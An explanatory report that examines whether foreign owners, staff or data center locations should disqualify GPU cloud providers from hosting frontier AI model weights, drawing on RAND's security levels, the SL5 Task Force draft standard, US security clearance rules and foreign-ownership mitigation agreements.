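# Whether foreign ties disqualify a GPU cloud from guarding AI model weights against state attackers

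## GPU clouds, model weights and the security levels

A GPU cloud, or neocloud, is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Its customers include frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models. Some hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google), also rent from GPU clouds when their own capacity runs short. When a lab trains or runs a model on rented chips, a copy of that model sits on machines that another company looks after.

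Many GPU clouds have foreign founders or investors, staff of many nationalities, or data centers in several countries. Some argue that such a company can never protect a frontier model against a determined foreign government. Others argue that the company or its customer can reduce the risk from each foreign tie. Much of the disagreement depends on what a provider's people can access and how strong an attacker the provider has to stop.

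### Model weights and why a state would steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. They are stored as files, which for a frontier model take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND. The weights are the product of the whole training process, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its parts. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

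The lab also loses control over how people use the model. A lab can refuse customers, watch for misuse and train a model to decline dangerous requests, but none of this binds someone running a private copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and pass the unrestricted model on to others. It also estimates that a rival country could erase years of technological disadvantage through such a theft.

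For a state, that lead is probably worth more than the money saved on training. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) mainly considers a lab that is close to automating AI research. A state that copied such a lab's model would gain a research workforce, limited mainly by the chips it had to run it on. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) argued that if the rival has already caught up, the incentive shifts from theft toward sabotage, because a setback at the wrong moment might be impossible to recover from. On that argument, access to a lab's machines stays valuable even when the weights are less worth stealing.

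According to a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), six Chinese companies drew billions of tokens out of US models from late 2024 onward, likely with their government's awareness. This is evidence of demand for American models, but the companies did not take weights. They used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation produces only an imitation and depends on access that a lab can try to cut off, while a stolen copy of the weights is the model itself and can be run without the lab's permission. Still, a state may have less need to steal weights if its companies can get much of what they want through a subscription. The labs are preparing for spies as well as imitators. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had been hiring from the CIA.

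### What a GPU cloud runs, and who can reach the weights

A GPU cloud site often involves more than one company. *Neoclouds* (2026), an industry survey by the newsletter Measured AI, divides the business into landlords, neoclouds and customers. Landlords, many of them former bitcoin miners, own the buildings and the power connections. Neoclouds lease the buildings, install chips and sell the computing on multi-year contracts.

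Running a cluster takes a building, power and cooling, a network, servers, management software and support staff, which expose the weights in different ways.

Power and cooling equipment never handles the weights, but the people who service it may work close to machines that do. Someone who can reach the servers can remove a drive or plug in a device. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The network is more sensitive because the weights cross it from storage to the servers. An engineer who configures the switches can set them to copy that traffic, which a thief could use if it is unencrypted.

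Each server normally also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator remotely restart the machine, replace its low-level software or start a different operating system. Anyone with the controller's password can change what the server runs. A higher layer of software assigns jobs to machines and connects them to storage. If the provider divides servers into virtual machines, the program that divides them can ordinarily read every virtual machine's memory. Support engineers may get temporary logins when a customer's job fails, and the crash files they collect can contain pieces of memory.

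Encrypting disks and network links closes several of these routes but not all of them, because a chip cannot ordinarily compute with encrypted numbers. While the model is running, a person with enough control over the machine can read the weights unless the hardware prevents it. Hardware protection of this kind is called confidential computing.

How many of these routes the provider's staff have depends on the hosting arrangement. Three are common.

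In a shared cloud, many customers use the same servers, and the provider runs everything beneath each customer's virtual machine. The provider's administrators may be able to access the disks, network and memory. Another customer could also gain access through a flaw in the isolation between virtual machines.

A dedicated cluster serves one customer. Frontier labs tend to want this arrangement. *Neoclouds* describes buyers who ask for thousands of linked chips, reserved for years and delivered on a fixed date. The lab may install its own operating system and keep its own encryption keys, but the provider's staff typically still replace broken parts, update low-level software and maintain the network. They have privileged access, meaning administrative rights or physical access that let a person bypass a system's ordinary limits. If a technician tampers with a server's low-level software,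 the lab's monitoring may not detect it, because that software runs beneath the lab's operating system.

The third arrangement is a lab-run cluster in a rented building. The lab controls the servers, network and software, while the landlord supplies space, power, cooling and usually guards. The landlord's staff have no logins, so they can reach the weights only physically, through doors, cables, drives and hidden devices. That leaves far fewer routes, but the risk is still serious because a drive holding several terabytes fits in a pocket. Labs can already rent without a neocloud. Anthropic signed directly with the landlord TeraWulf for a campus in Kentucky, at roughly $19 billion over 20 years.

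You cannot infer a company's role at a site from its label or from whether it owns the chips. Crusoe counts as a neocloud, but its role at the campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI is closer to a landlord's. Crusoe built the campus, while Oracle supplies and installs the chips and runs its own cloud on them. Under one financing plan, an investment vehicle buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for use in data centers that Fluidstack, another neocloud, operates. Judging the risk of theft at such a site requires knowing who administers the servers, which a chip lease need not specify.

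### The main providers

The table covers seven companies and draws mainly on *Neoclouds*. IREN, a converted bitcoin miner, belongs partly to the landlord layer but now also sells its own AI cloud.

| Company | Origin, base and notable foreign holders | Where it operates or is building | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | US company, founded in 2017; based in New Jersey | 49 data centers, about 42 of them in the US | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta |
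| Nebius | The renamed Yandex, which sold its Russian businesses in 2024; based in Amsterdam | US and Europe | Microsoft, Meta, Reflection AI |
| Nscale | UK company that grew out of the bitcoin miner Arkon Energy; Norway's Aker holds 22.8% | US, UK, Norway, Portugal | Microsoft |
| Crusoe | US company, founded in Denver in 2018; Abu Dhabi's Mubadala co-led a $1.375 billion funding round in 2025 | Chiefly US | Oracle (for OpenAI), Microsoft, Meta, Google |
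| Lambda | US company, founded in 2012; based in California | Chiefly US | Microsoft |
| Fluidstack | Founded at Oxford University in 2017; announced a move from London to New York in December 2025 | Chiefly US, with five leased sites there | Anthropic, Mistral |
| IREN | Founded in Australia | US and Canada | Microsoft, Fluidstack |

Foreign ties are common in this group, but they differ considerably. Aker is Nscale's largest shareholder. Mubadala is one of several investors in a company that Americans founded and run. Fluidstack's tie is mostly its foreign origin. A list of countries also doesn't show where the administrators are, since an engineer in one country can manage servers in another.

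The customer column shows that neoclouds and hyperscalers are hard to separate. Microsoft is an anchor customer of every company in the table except Fluidstack, and it accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Google guarantees Fluidstack's leases at its five US sites. A lab that chose a hyperscaler to avoid the neoclouds could still end up on a neocloud's machines unless its contract ruled that out.

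### RAND's five security levels

The protection a system needs depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has every protection of SL1 to SL3.

- SL1: the system can likely stop amateurs (OC1), such as hobbyists and people who attack at random.
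- SL2: it can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) who put moderate effort into any one target.
- SL3: it can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees (OC3).
- SL4: it can likely stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies (OC4), of a kind that the top states can run more than 100 times a year.
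- SL5: one could plausibly claim that it stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5), which mount only a handful of them.

The classes describe operations rather than organizations, so one intelligence agency may run many OC4 operations and occasionally an OC5 operation against a target its government badly wants. SL3 explicitly includes insider threats, but an employee whom a foreign service has recruited, equipped and coached is part of a state operation. Defenses that would catch someone copying files out of anger may not catch that employee.

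To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack methods in nine groups, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with it against an average technology company. A defense enters the scale at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. Eight methods were rated infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered them. Strength in one group does not make up for weakness in another, because even excellent software security can't stop someone from walking out with a drive.

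The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presents its lists of measures as benchmarks to inform security teams, not as a complete standard. A provider that implemented every SL5 measure would have strong evidence of effort but weaker evidence that it could keep out the most capable attackers.

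Thiergart and colleagues quantify that attacker in a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort of security staff from the labs, government specialists and data center operators. They assume an operation comparable to about 1,000 experts, with knowledge years ahead of public research, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation would also have the infrastructure and access that a state builds up over decades. A billion dollars is about 13 times the reported cost of training GPT-4. Nobody would spend that just to save on training, so the figure makes most sense for a model that the attacker could not soon build at any price.

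### Where the labs stand

In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. RAND has since published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a plan for purpose-built SL5 facilities that would run trained models, and the SL5 Task Force wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. However, according to the task force's page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current practices at frontier labs do not reach SL5, and on the present path automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does.

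In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most of the labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, while a few might have begun on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. Thiergart presented this as a personal impression from working with the companies.

The latest estimate dates from December 4, 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security reviews of the two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the story, two people familiar with the matter placed both labs at or just below SL3. That would mean little visible change in eighteen months, although the earlier estimate came from different people using different methods. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint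 about precision but a less persuasive defense against the main finding, because in its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic treated state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws as out of scope for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, meets that standard.

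## What the top security levels require of owners and staff

No lab has reached SL4 or SL5, so the dispute over foreign ties is about whom a lab could let near its weights once it tries to get there. The argument for excluding a provider runs as follows:

1. A foreign state can put pressure on the provider's owner, on one of its employees or on one of its sites.
2. That pressure can reach the weights.
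3. No safeguard lowers the risk enough at SL4 or SL5.
4. The foreign tie therefore disqualifies the provider.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about GPU clouds, but similar arguments appear in US policy toward AI labs' own employees and in writing about overseas data centers.

### Who holds a version of it, and who rejects it

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the order, which told the company to suspend access by "any foreign national", including its own employees. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The same article cites a news report that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at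 US labs from frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order.

On June 26, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, from the rule on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models.

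For two weeks, officials treated nationality as reason enough to cut off a lab's own staff from its models, whatever safeguards the lab had. The order is still a weak precedent for protecting weights, because it controlled who could use the models, and being able to prompt a model doesn't let someone copy it. Its stated purpose was also much narrower than its reach. Reuters reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

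Other sources make only part of this argument. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that a site's location, ownership and host country create security risks that companies miss when they make ordinary commercial decisions. This supports the first two premises, but companies may still be able to reduce the risks they overlook. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with US security clearances, argued in 2025 that a secure AI program cannot exist without "cleared, vetted professionals" to develop, test and monitor it. Applied strictly, that would exclude most foreign nationals, because they cannot get a clearance.

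Just Security rejects exclusion outright and argues that labs should vet people according to what they can access. It says that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and that a ban would push such people toward competitors. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the June order, arguing that it could help US adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggests that applying the same rule to every lab might make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them.

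These arguments are mostly about what a country loses by turning away most of its best researchers, whom it can't replace. They have less force against excluding a GPU cloud, because a lab that turns down one provider can look for another, although chips are scarce.

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), the most detailed public criticism of GPU clouds' security, doesn't rely on nationality either. It describes extensive tests on 32 clusters from 25 providers, which found outdated software, badly configured networks and, in one case, a way for one customer to run code on another customer's machines. A company with an entirely American staff can make all of these mistakes. However, tests that a customer can run would not reveal an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service, so the results provide little evidence about the first premise.

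### How far pressure gets a state

RAND's attack scores include five ways of putting pressure on people. The table converts them into rough chances of success.

| Method | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Standard state operations (OC4) | Top-priority state operations (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extorting an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
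| Training someone to get hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Gaining leverage over the organization, for example by investing in it | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Getting leaders to approve access | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

The figures leave little doubt about the first premise, but they describe targets without SL4 or SL5 defenses, and most of the methods work without any foreign tie. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen, an American FBI agent who said he spied for money, and two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing military information to China in exchange for bribes. Recruiters can also lie about who they work for. An engineer who thinks AI companies are too secretive might hand files to a supposed transparency campaign and never learn that a foreign intelligence service ran it.

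Foreign ties matter where they give a state leverage it would otherwise lack. Russia has been accused of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. An engineer with relatives in an attacker's territory is more exposed to this kind of threat than most colleagues. Ownership can be even more useful to a state. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it to access the classified information of dozens of countries over several decades. A state can also use force at sites within its physical control. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

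Whether the pressure leads to access to the weights depends on the hosting arrangement. For example, an investor with no login has to work through someone who has one.

The third premise can mean two things. If it means that some risk will always remain, it is true of every provider and every lab, and it would disqualify them all. It would also set a stricter standard than SL4 or SL5, neither of which requires stopping every operation. To single out a provider with foreign ties, the premise has to mean that the tie leaves too much risk after every safeguard, while a comparable domestic provider would pass. Anyone arguing for disqualification has to show this case by case, unless the standards already prohibit foreign ties.

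### What RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5

Under one of RAND's SL4 measures, "Vetting of investors and other positions of influence", the organization vets its investors thoroughly so that inappropriate pressure cannot undermine the security of its assets. RAND suggests using the US government's guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to work out which roles and relationships to vet, but notes that the government developed them for a different purpose. The government uses them to decide whether companies may do classified work, and even there it accepts some foreign owners under agreements that limit their power.

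RAND wrote its measures for labs, so the investors to be vetted are the lab's own. The measures extend to a GPU cloud through an SL3 requirement that any supplier whose staff or services could access sensitive material have security comparable to the lab's. A cloud with access to an SL4 lab's weights would therefore have to vet its own investors. RAND names no country and sets no maximum shareholding, and vetting implies that some investors will pass.

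There is good reason to be stricter with owners than with technicians. SL4 requires four independent layers of security and SL5 requires eight, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. A bribed technician might get through one or two, but a controlling owner could weaken several at once by cutting the security budget, replacing the head of security or changing who approves access. RAND's SL4 list partly addresses this risk with a security team veto over decisions that might undermine security, but whoever controls the company can usually replace the people who hold the veto.

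At RAND's SL4, employees with direct access to the weights would go through a program modeled on the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. It would include some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. At SL5, nobody may interact with the system alone. People with access to sensitive material would also get physical protection and counterintelligence support, to make them harder to threaten or extort. An engineer with family in a hostile country would benefit from that protection more than most, although guarding the engineer would do little to protect relatives abroad.

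RAND's experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. If the first group is right, a provider that gives hundreds of administrators access cannot secure the weights, whatever the administrators' nationalities.

The one flat prohibition in RAND's SL4 list bars third parties of any nationality from ever having access to the weights or to the protected setup that holds them. Read literally, this keeps out Amazon's technicians as well as those of Nebius. RAND suspects that a lab cannot meet its SL4 storage rules with a standard cloud service, though "a more boutique service" might meet them. It considers any cloud too weak if the lab's hardware does not have at least a separate room. A shared cloud therefore fails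 at SL4 whoever owns it, while a foreign-owned provider that handed over a locked hall and never went in again might comply.

The SL5 rule on hardware suppliers comes closest to excluding foreign-owned companies. A lab may use outside hardware only if well-informed and highly reliable sources continuously vet and recommend it. RAND gives the example of a short list of trusted suppliers from the national security community. A GPU cloud that buys, configures and repairs a lab's servers could reasonably fall under this rule. The US officials who draw up such a list might leave foreign-owned companies off it, though nothing in RAND's wording requires them to.

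Nevo, RAND's lead author, has since gone further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which recommends that the government consider lists of trusted suppliers and special oversight of foreign components. It also calls for SL5 data centers that the US government owns and runs with private partners, so no GPU cloud, American or foreign, could own one. Physical access would be limited to "vetted individuals necessary for its operation". The plan includes no citizenship requirement, but a facility under the Defense or Energy Department would probably have one.

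### What the comparison with Top Secret would bring in

RAND's SL5 list also calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI). The government classifies information as Top Secret if its disclosure could be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. SCI further limits certain information to Top Secret holders approved for a particular compartment, but it is not a higher clearance.

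RAND applies the comparison to systems that contain the weights or have access to them. It refers labs to the government's specifications for building secure facilities and adds that they do not need government accreditation. The passage doesn't mention personal clearances. Still, the government protects a Top Secret system partly by controlling who may use it, so it is fair to argue that equivalent protection has to cover people as well as facilities.

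If a lab took that view and required actual clearances, its staff could not apply on their own, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process* by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues. A government agency has to sponsor them, find them eligible, grant the clearance and confirm that they need the specific information for their work. Early checks cover identity, citizenship, credit and law enforcement records. A background investigation follows, and clearance holders then stay under automated monitoring.

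Only US citizens can obtain these clearances. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) notes that this excludes a significant portion of the AI experts in the country. The rule also excludes permanent residents, even though export-control law counts them as US persons. Foreign birth alone does not disqualify an applicant, and naturalized citizens and dual nationals can apply. Officials deciding whether to grant a clearance weigh foreign influence and foreign preference alongside other factors, such as financial vulnerability.

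The rules allow narrow exceptions for non-citizens, but an operator could not staff a data center through them. Under the US rules for contractors, a foreign national with rare and urgently needed expertise can receive a Limited Access Authorization, which covers specified information for a specific contract. It goes no higher than Secret, so it would not help with a Top Secret system. The intelligence agencies' standard for SCI also normally requires citizenship but allows exceptions for a compelling need.

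A literal clearance rule would bar a provider's non-citizen employees from the protected systems. It would also bar most of its American employees, because a lab's weights are not classified and government agencies ordinarily have no reason to sponsor clearances for the technicians who look after them. The rule would exclude individuals rather than companies, so a foreign-owned provider could in principle comply by assigning only cleared Americans to the site, while an American company with uncleared staff would not comply.

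### What the SL5 Standard adds, and what it only quotes

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues replaces clearances with the top level of the task force's private vetting scheme, which grades positions by how much access they give.

The draft can look stricter about nationality than it is, because citizenship and company ownership appear as possible tests only in text it reprints from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft is a set of additions to NIST's catalog of security controls. For each control, Thiergart and colleagues reprint NIST's requirement and discussion, then add their own guidance.

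One of these controls, SA-21, requires outside developers of a designated system to have suitable authorization and to meet any further criteria the organization sets. In its discussion of the control, NIST lists "clearances, background checks, citizenship, and nationality" as criteria and says that judging a developer's trustworthiness may include reviewing the company's ownership. Thiergart and colleagues add only that labs should follow NIST's supply-chain guide and include outside developers in the vetting scheme. They don't specify the criteria, so under the draft's general rule each lab sets its own. A lab could therefore satisfy SA-21 whether it admitted only US citizens or also admitted vetted foreigners.

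SR-6 covers reviews of suppliers. NIST's discussion includes FOCI among the things a review examines, so a lab that never asked who owned its GPU cloud would have trouble claiming it had reviewed the supplier properly. The added guidance calls for continuously assessing every supplier against the same baseline of security, integrity, resilience, quality, trustworthiness and authenticity. A foreign owner could count against a supplier's trustworthiness, but neither NIST nor the task force says how much foreign ownership is too much.

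Appendix A, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote themselves, lists "Screening equivalency standards for non-US citizens and international offices" among its unresolved questions. This suggests that they didn't mean to exclude non-citizens, but it doesn't amount to permission to employ them. Until the question is answered, a lab has no agreed way to show that a check on an engineer in Oslo is as good as a check on one in Ohio. For an engineer from a country that shares no records, there may be no equivalent check.

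The draft's rules on visitors are looser than RAND's. Vendors without the top vetting level may enter the protected area if someone who has it escorts them continuously and the lab logs everything they do. A foreign provider's repair technician could therefore work beside the racks under supervision, which RAND's ban on third parties would not allow. Thiergart and colleagues also thank the security chief of Fluidstack, a company of British origin, for contributing to the work. This suggests that the task force thinks companies of foreign origin could still qualify, though it doesn't certify Fluidstack for anything.

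A later version could be stricter. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say that labs may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts, which would bring in clearances and their citizenship rule. They also plan to build the full standard on the Defense Department's rules for clouds that hold Secret data, which have citizenship requirements too. For now, neither RAND's list nor the draft automatically bars a provider with foreign owners, staff or sites, so anyone who wants to exclude one has to base the argument on the risk it poses.

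### Allies, adversaries and whose weights they are

That argument depends heavily on which state the tie leads to. The first premise refers to "a foreign state", but the state that can put pressure on the provider may not be the one that wants the weights. Aker's stake gives Norway more influence over Nscale than China has. Chinese intelligence would have to get leverage over Aker before the stake could help China, and it could try the same with an American shareholder. If China controls the provider, however, the likely attacker can give it orders, so the third premise is plausible, at least if the provider's staff can reach the weights.

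The June order did not make this distinction. DW cited a newspaper's observation that the order could lock out Anthropic employees in allied countries such as Canada and the UK. Older US rules do distinguish, as Just Security explains. Some export-license exceptions let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. For weapons-related technical data, the policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. Yet under a provision in the same weapons rules, nationality alone does not prohibit access, and a company may make certain transfers if it screens employees for substantive contacts with listed countries, such as regular travel, continuing relationships or business ties. Under that approach, a Canadian with a business in Shenzhen could be a greater concern than one without, which seems closer to how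 states recruit insiders.

Whether a provider is foreign also depends on whose weights it is guarding. Nebius is foreign to a US lab, but Interconnected's *Europe's Hidden Sovereign AI Gem* presents it as a way for Europe to depend less on foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes how Nvidia has promoted the idea that countries should prioritize national ownership of AI development, while selling them the tools for it. If any foreign tie disqualified a provider, the French lab Mistral would have to give up Fluidstack and could not turn to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The US being an ally would not remove the worry, since Crypto AG's customers also bought from a company in a country they had no reason to fear.

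Some ties, such as Mubadala's investment in Crusoe, are neither clearly friendly nor clearly hostile. The United Arab Emirates is a US partner that has agreed to host frontier data centers, but it is not a treaty ally and has its own relations with China. A lab would learn more from finding out what Mubadala can make Crusoe do than from choosing between those labels.

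## Foreign owners and investors

How easily an owner could get someone inside a provider to take the weights or weaken their protections depends on the rights attached to the investment. A list of shareholders and percentages often doesn't show those rights, and the owner's nationality isn't always clear either. *Corporate National Identity* (Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak, 2026) argues that a company's nationality is no longer a fixed legal attribute, and that state influence over private firms now matters alongside traditional tests such as place of incorporation.

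### How an owner could reach the weights

Foreign owners have the most influence through their votes. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, who chooses the head of security and sets the budget. A controlling owner could install a chief executive who moves server maintenance to the parent company's engineers. Companies often share staff with a parent to save money, so this might not look like espionage. Once those engineers have privileged access, they can reach the weights in the same ways as the provider's own administrators. The same owner would gain much less if the company only rented a building to a lab that ran its own cluster. The new chief executive could replace the guards but could not give out logins to the servers, because the company would have none.

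An investor with one board seat out of seven cannot appoint anyone, but its director can question managers and read the board papers, which might cover large contracts, security incidents and audit results. An investor without a seat can negotiate similar access through information rights, such as monthly accounts or site visits. None of this material contains the weights, but it could help an intelligence service work out which building holds a particular lab's cluster, who runs it and which weaknesses the company has not fixed.

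Lenders can have influence over a cloud company without owning any shares. A loan agreement may let the lender veto asset sales or a change of management, and a default may entitle the lender to seize the chips. Sometimes the financier owns the machines from the start. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that an arm of AVIC, a Chinese state-backed aviation and defense conglomerate, financed 128 servers valued at $57 million and leased them to a cloud company, Century Litong. The records don't suggest that AVIC misused the servers. But if a cloud company in that position defaulted, the financier could try to repossess the machines, along with any drives that customers had not wiped. A lab can protect itself by encrypting the drives, keeping the keys and securing a contractual right to erase the drives before the financier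 takes them.

A foreign government can also order a parent company to use whatever rights it has. China's National Intelligence Law, for example, requires Chinese organizations to assist state intelligence work. Such an order does not bind an American director of a US subsidiary, who can refuse it. A parent with a majority of the votes could then replace the director, but a parent with 3% could not. A parent's promise to refuse such orders is weak protection because its government may not let it keep the promise, so removing the parent's rights is safer.

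### Which holdings give real power

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a US company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, even if it has never used it, to direct or decide matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power can be indirect, and it can come from a contract or from influence over the election of a single director.

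The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks, has its own definition of control. The definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control*, covers the power to decide important matters through a majority, "a dominant minority", board representation, a special share or an informal agreement to act together.

A passive 3% stake in a listed company normally gives no such power. The holder gets the same information as other shareholders and 3% of the votes. However, some companies issue shares with different voting rights. If the 3% holder's shares carried ten votes each and everyone else's carried one, the holder would have about 24% of the votes. A 3% investor with a board seat would learn more about the company than a passive investor with 9%.

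The influence of a larger minority stake depends on how many other shareholders vote. An owner with 23% of the shares, about what Aker holds in Nscale, casts 38% of the votes if only 60% of shares are voted. In a private company, most investors are likely to vote, so the shareholder agreement matters more than turnout. It may give a minority investor a veto over the budget or the choice of chief executive.

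### The US remedies in order of strength

A company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot get approval to hold classified information until the company and the government agency that oversees it put suitable safeguards in place. If no safeguard would be enough, the agency must refuse approval. The agency considers the company's record, the sensitivity of the information, the size and source of the foreign interest, and any foreign government ownership.

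The table shows the five main remedies for foreign ownership. It is based on the federal rule and on *Mitigation Agreements*, guidance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees cleared contractors.

| Remedy | When it is used | Who sits on the board | What the owner may still learn | What the company may hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a seat | No representative of the owner | Ordinary shareholder information | Anything its own clearance allows |
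| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a seat but does not control the company | The owner's representative and at least one cleared US outside director | Business matters, but no classified information | Anything its own clearance allows |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Three cleared US outside directors, one or two cleared US officers, and one or two representatives of the owner | Business matters, but no classified information | Up to ordinary Secret material; the most sensitive categories may need an extra test |
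| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Three cleared US proxy holders, who elect any other directors | Little beyond basic financial data | Anything its own clearance allows |
| Voting trust | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Three cleared US trustees, who elect any other directors | Little beyond basic financial data | Anything its own clearance allows |

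A board resolution is mostly a written commitment in which the board names the foreign shareholders, certifies that they can be kept away from classified information, and promises not to give them influential positions. This is light protection, but it is meant for owners who already have little power.

Security control agreements and special security agreements let the foreign owner have a say in the business. Both create a security committee of cleared directors, who must be US citizens. Under a special security agreement, this committee decides how much notice the owner's people must give before routine business visits. The company also needs a plan for controlling its technology and another covering email, telephone calls and video meetings with the owner. These plans matter for a GPU cloud because an informal call between engineers could reveal as much about a site as a board meeting.

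Proxy agreements and voting trusts go further by taking away the owner's votes. The proxy holders or trustees must live in the United States and have had no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. They run the company independently, but still need the owner's approval to sell a substantial part of its assets, pledge its stock, merge it, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy. According to FindLaw's *Foreign Acquisitions of Defense Contractors*, owners typically get little information beyond basic financial data. In a voting trust, the owner also transfers legal title to the trustees. DCSA calls the two arrangements "substantially identical", and Corporate Compliance Insights ranks the proxy agreement as the most intrusive, so the order of the last two rows means little.

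The company must also be able to survive without the owner. A GPU cloud that relies on its parent to finance chips or uses the parent's software to manage its clusters would have trouble meeting this condition. It might first have to find new lenders or rebuild its management system.

The government has separate remedies for foreign influence that doesn't come from shares. A company can renegotiate or end a foreign loan, reduce its dependence on foreign income, or put its sensitive work in a separate unit. A lab that checks only a provider's shareholders would miss the problems these measures address.

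A lab can write much of this system into a contract, but the contract would be weaker. Because the lab's weights are not classified, DCSA would not ordinarily vet the directors, hold the annual compliance meeting or threaten to withdraw a clearance. The lab would have to pay auditors to check compliance and be willing to move its cluster if they found serious violations, which is hard to do when chips are scarce. The government's system also applies only to US companies. To follow it closely, Nebius or Nscale would have to run the lab's site through a US subsidiary with its own board, staff and administrative systems.

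### The extra test for the most sensitive material

Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner still effectively owns or controls the company, and cleared outsiders only monitor how the owner uses that power. For this reason, the government may require a national interest determination before the company can receive "proscribed information", which covers Top Secret information, SCI, special access programs, communications security material and certain nuclear secrets.

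The overseeing agency must find that giving the company access is consistent with US national security interests. For three of the categories, another agency must also agree: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for SCI, the Energy Department for nuclear secrets and the National Security Agency for communications security. If that agency refuses, the company cannot receive information in that category. Companies under a proxy agreement or voting trust do not need this finding because the government considers that these arrangements can effectively negate foreign control.

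Under section 842 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, in force since October 2020, a US subsidiary operating under a special security agreement does not need a determination if all its parent companies are in the "national technology and industrial base". That group consists of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and, since a later amendment, New Zealand. A US subsidiary of Nscale might qualify through its British parent, but an agency would first have to decide whether Aker, a Norwegian company, is also a parent because of its stake. A US subsidiary of Nebius would not qualify, because its parent is Dutch and the Netherlands is outside the group.

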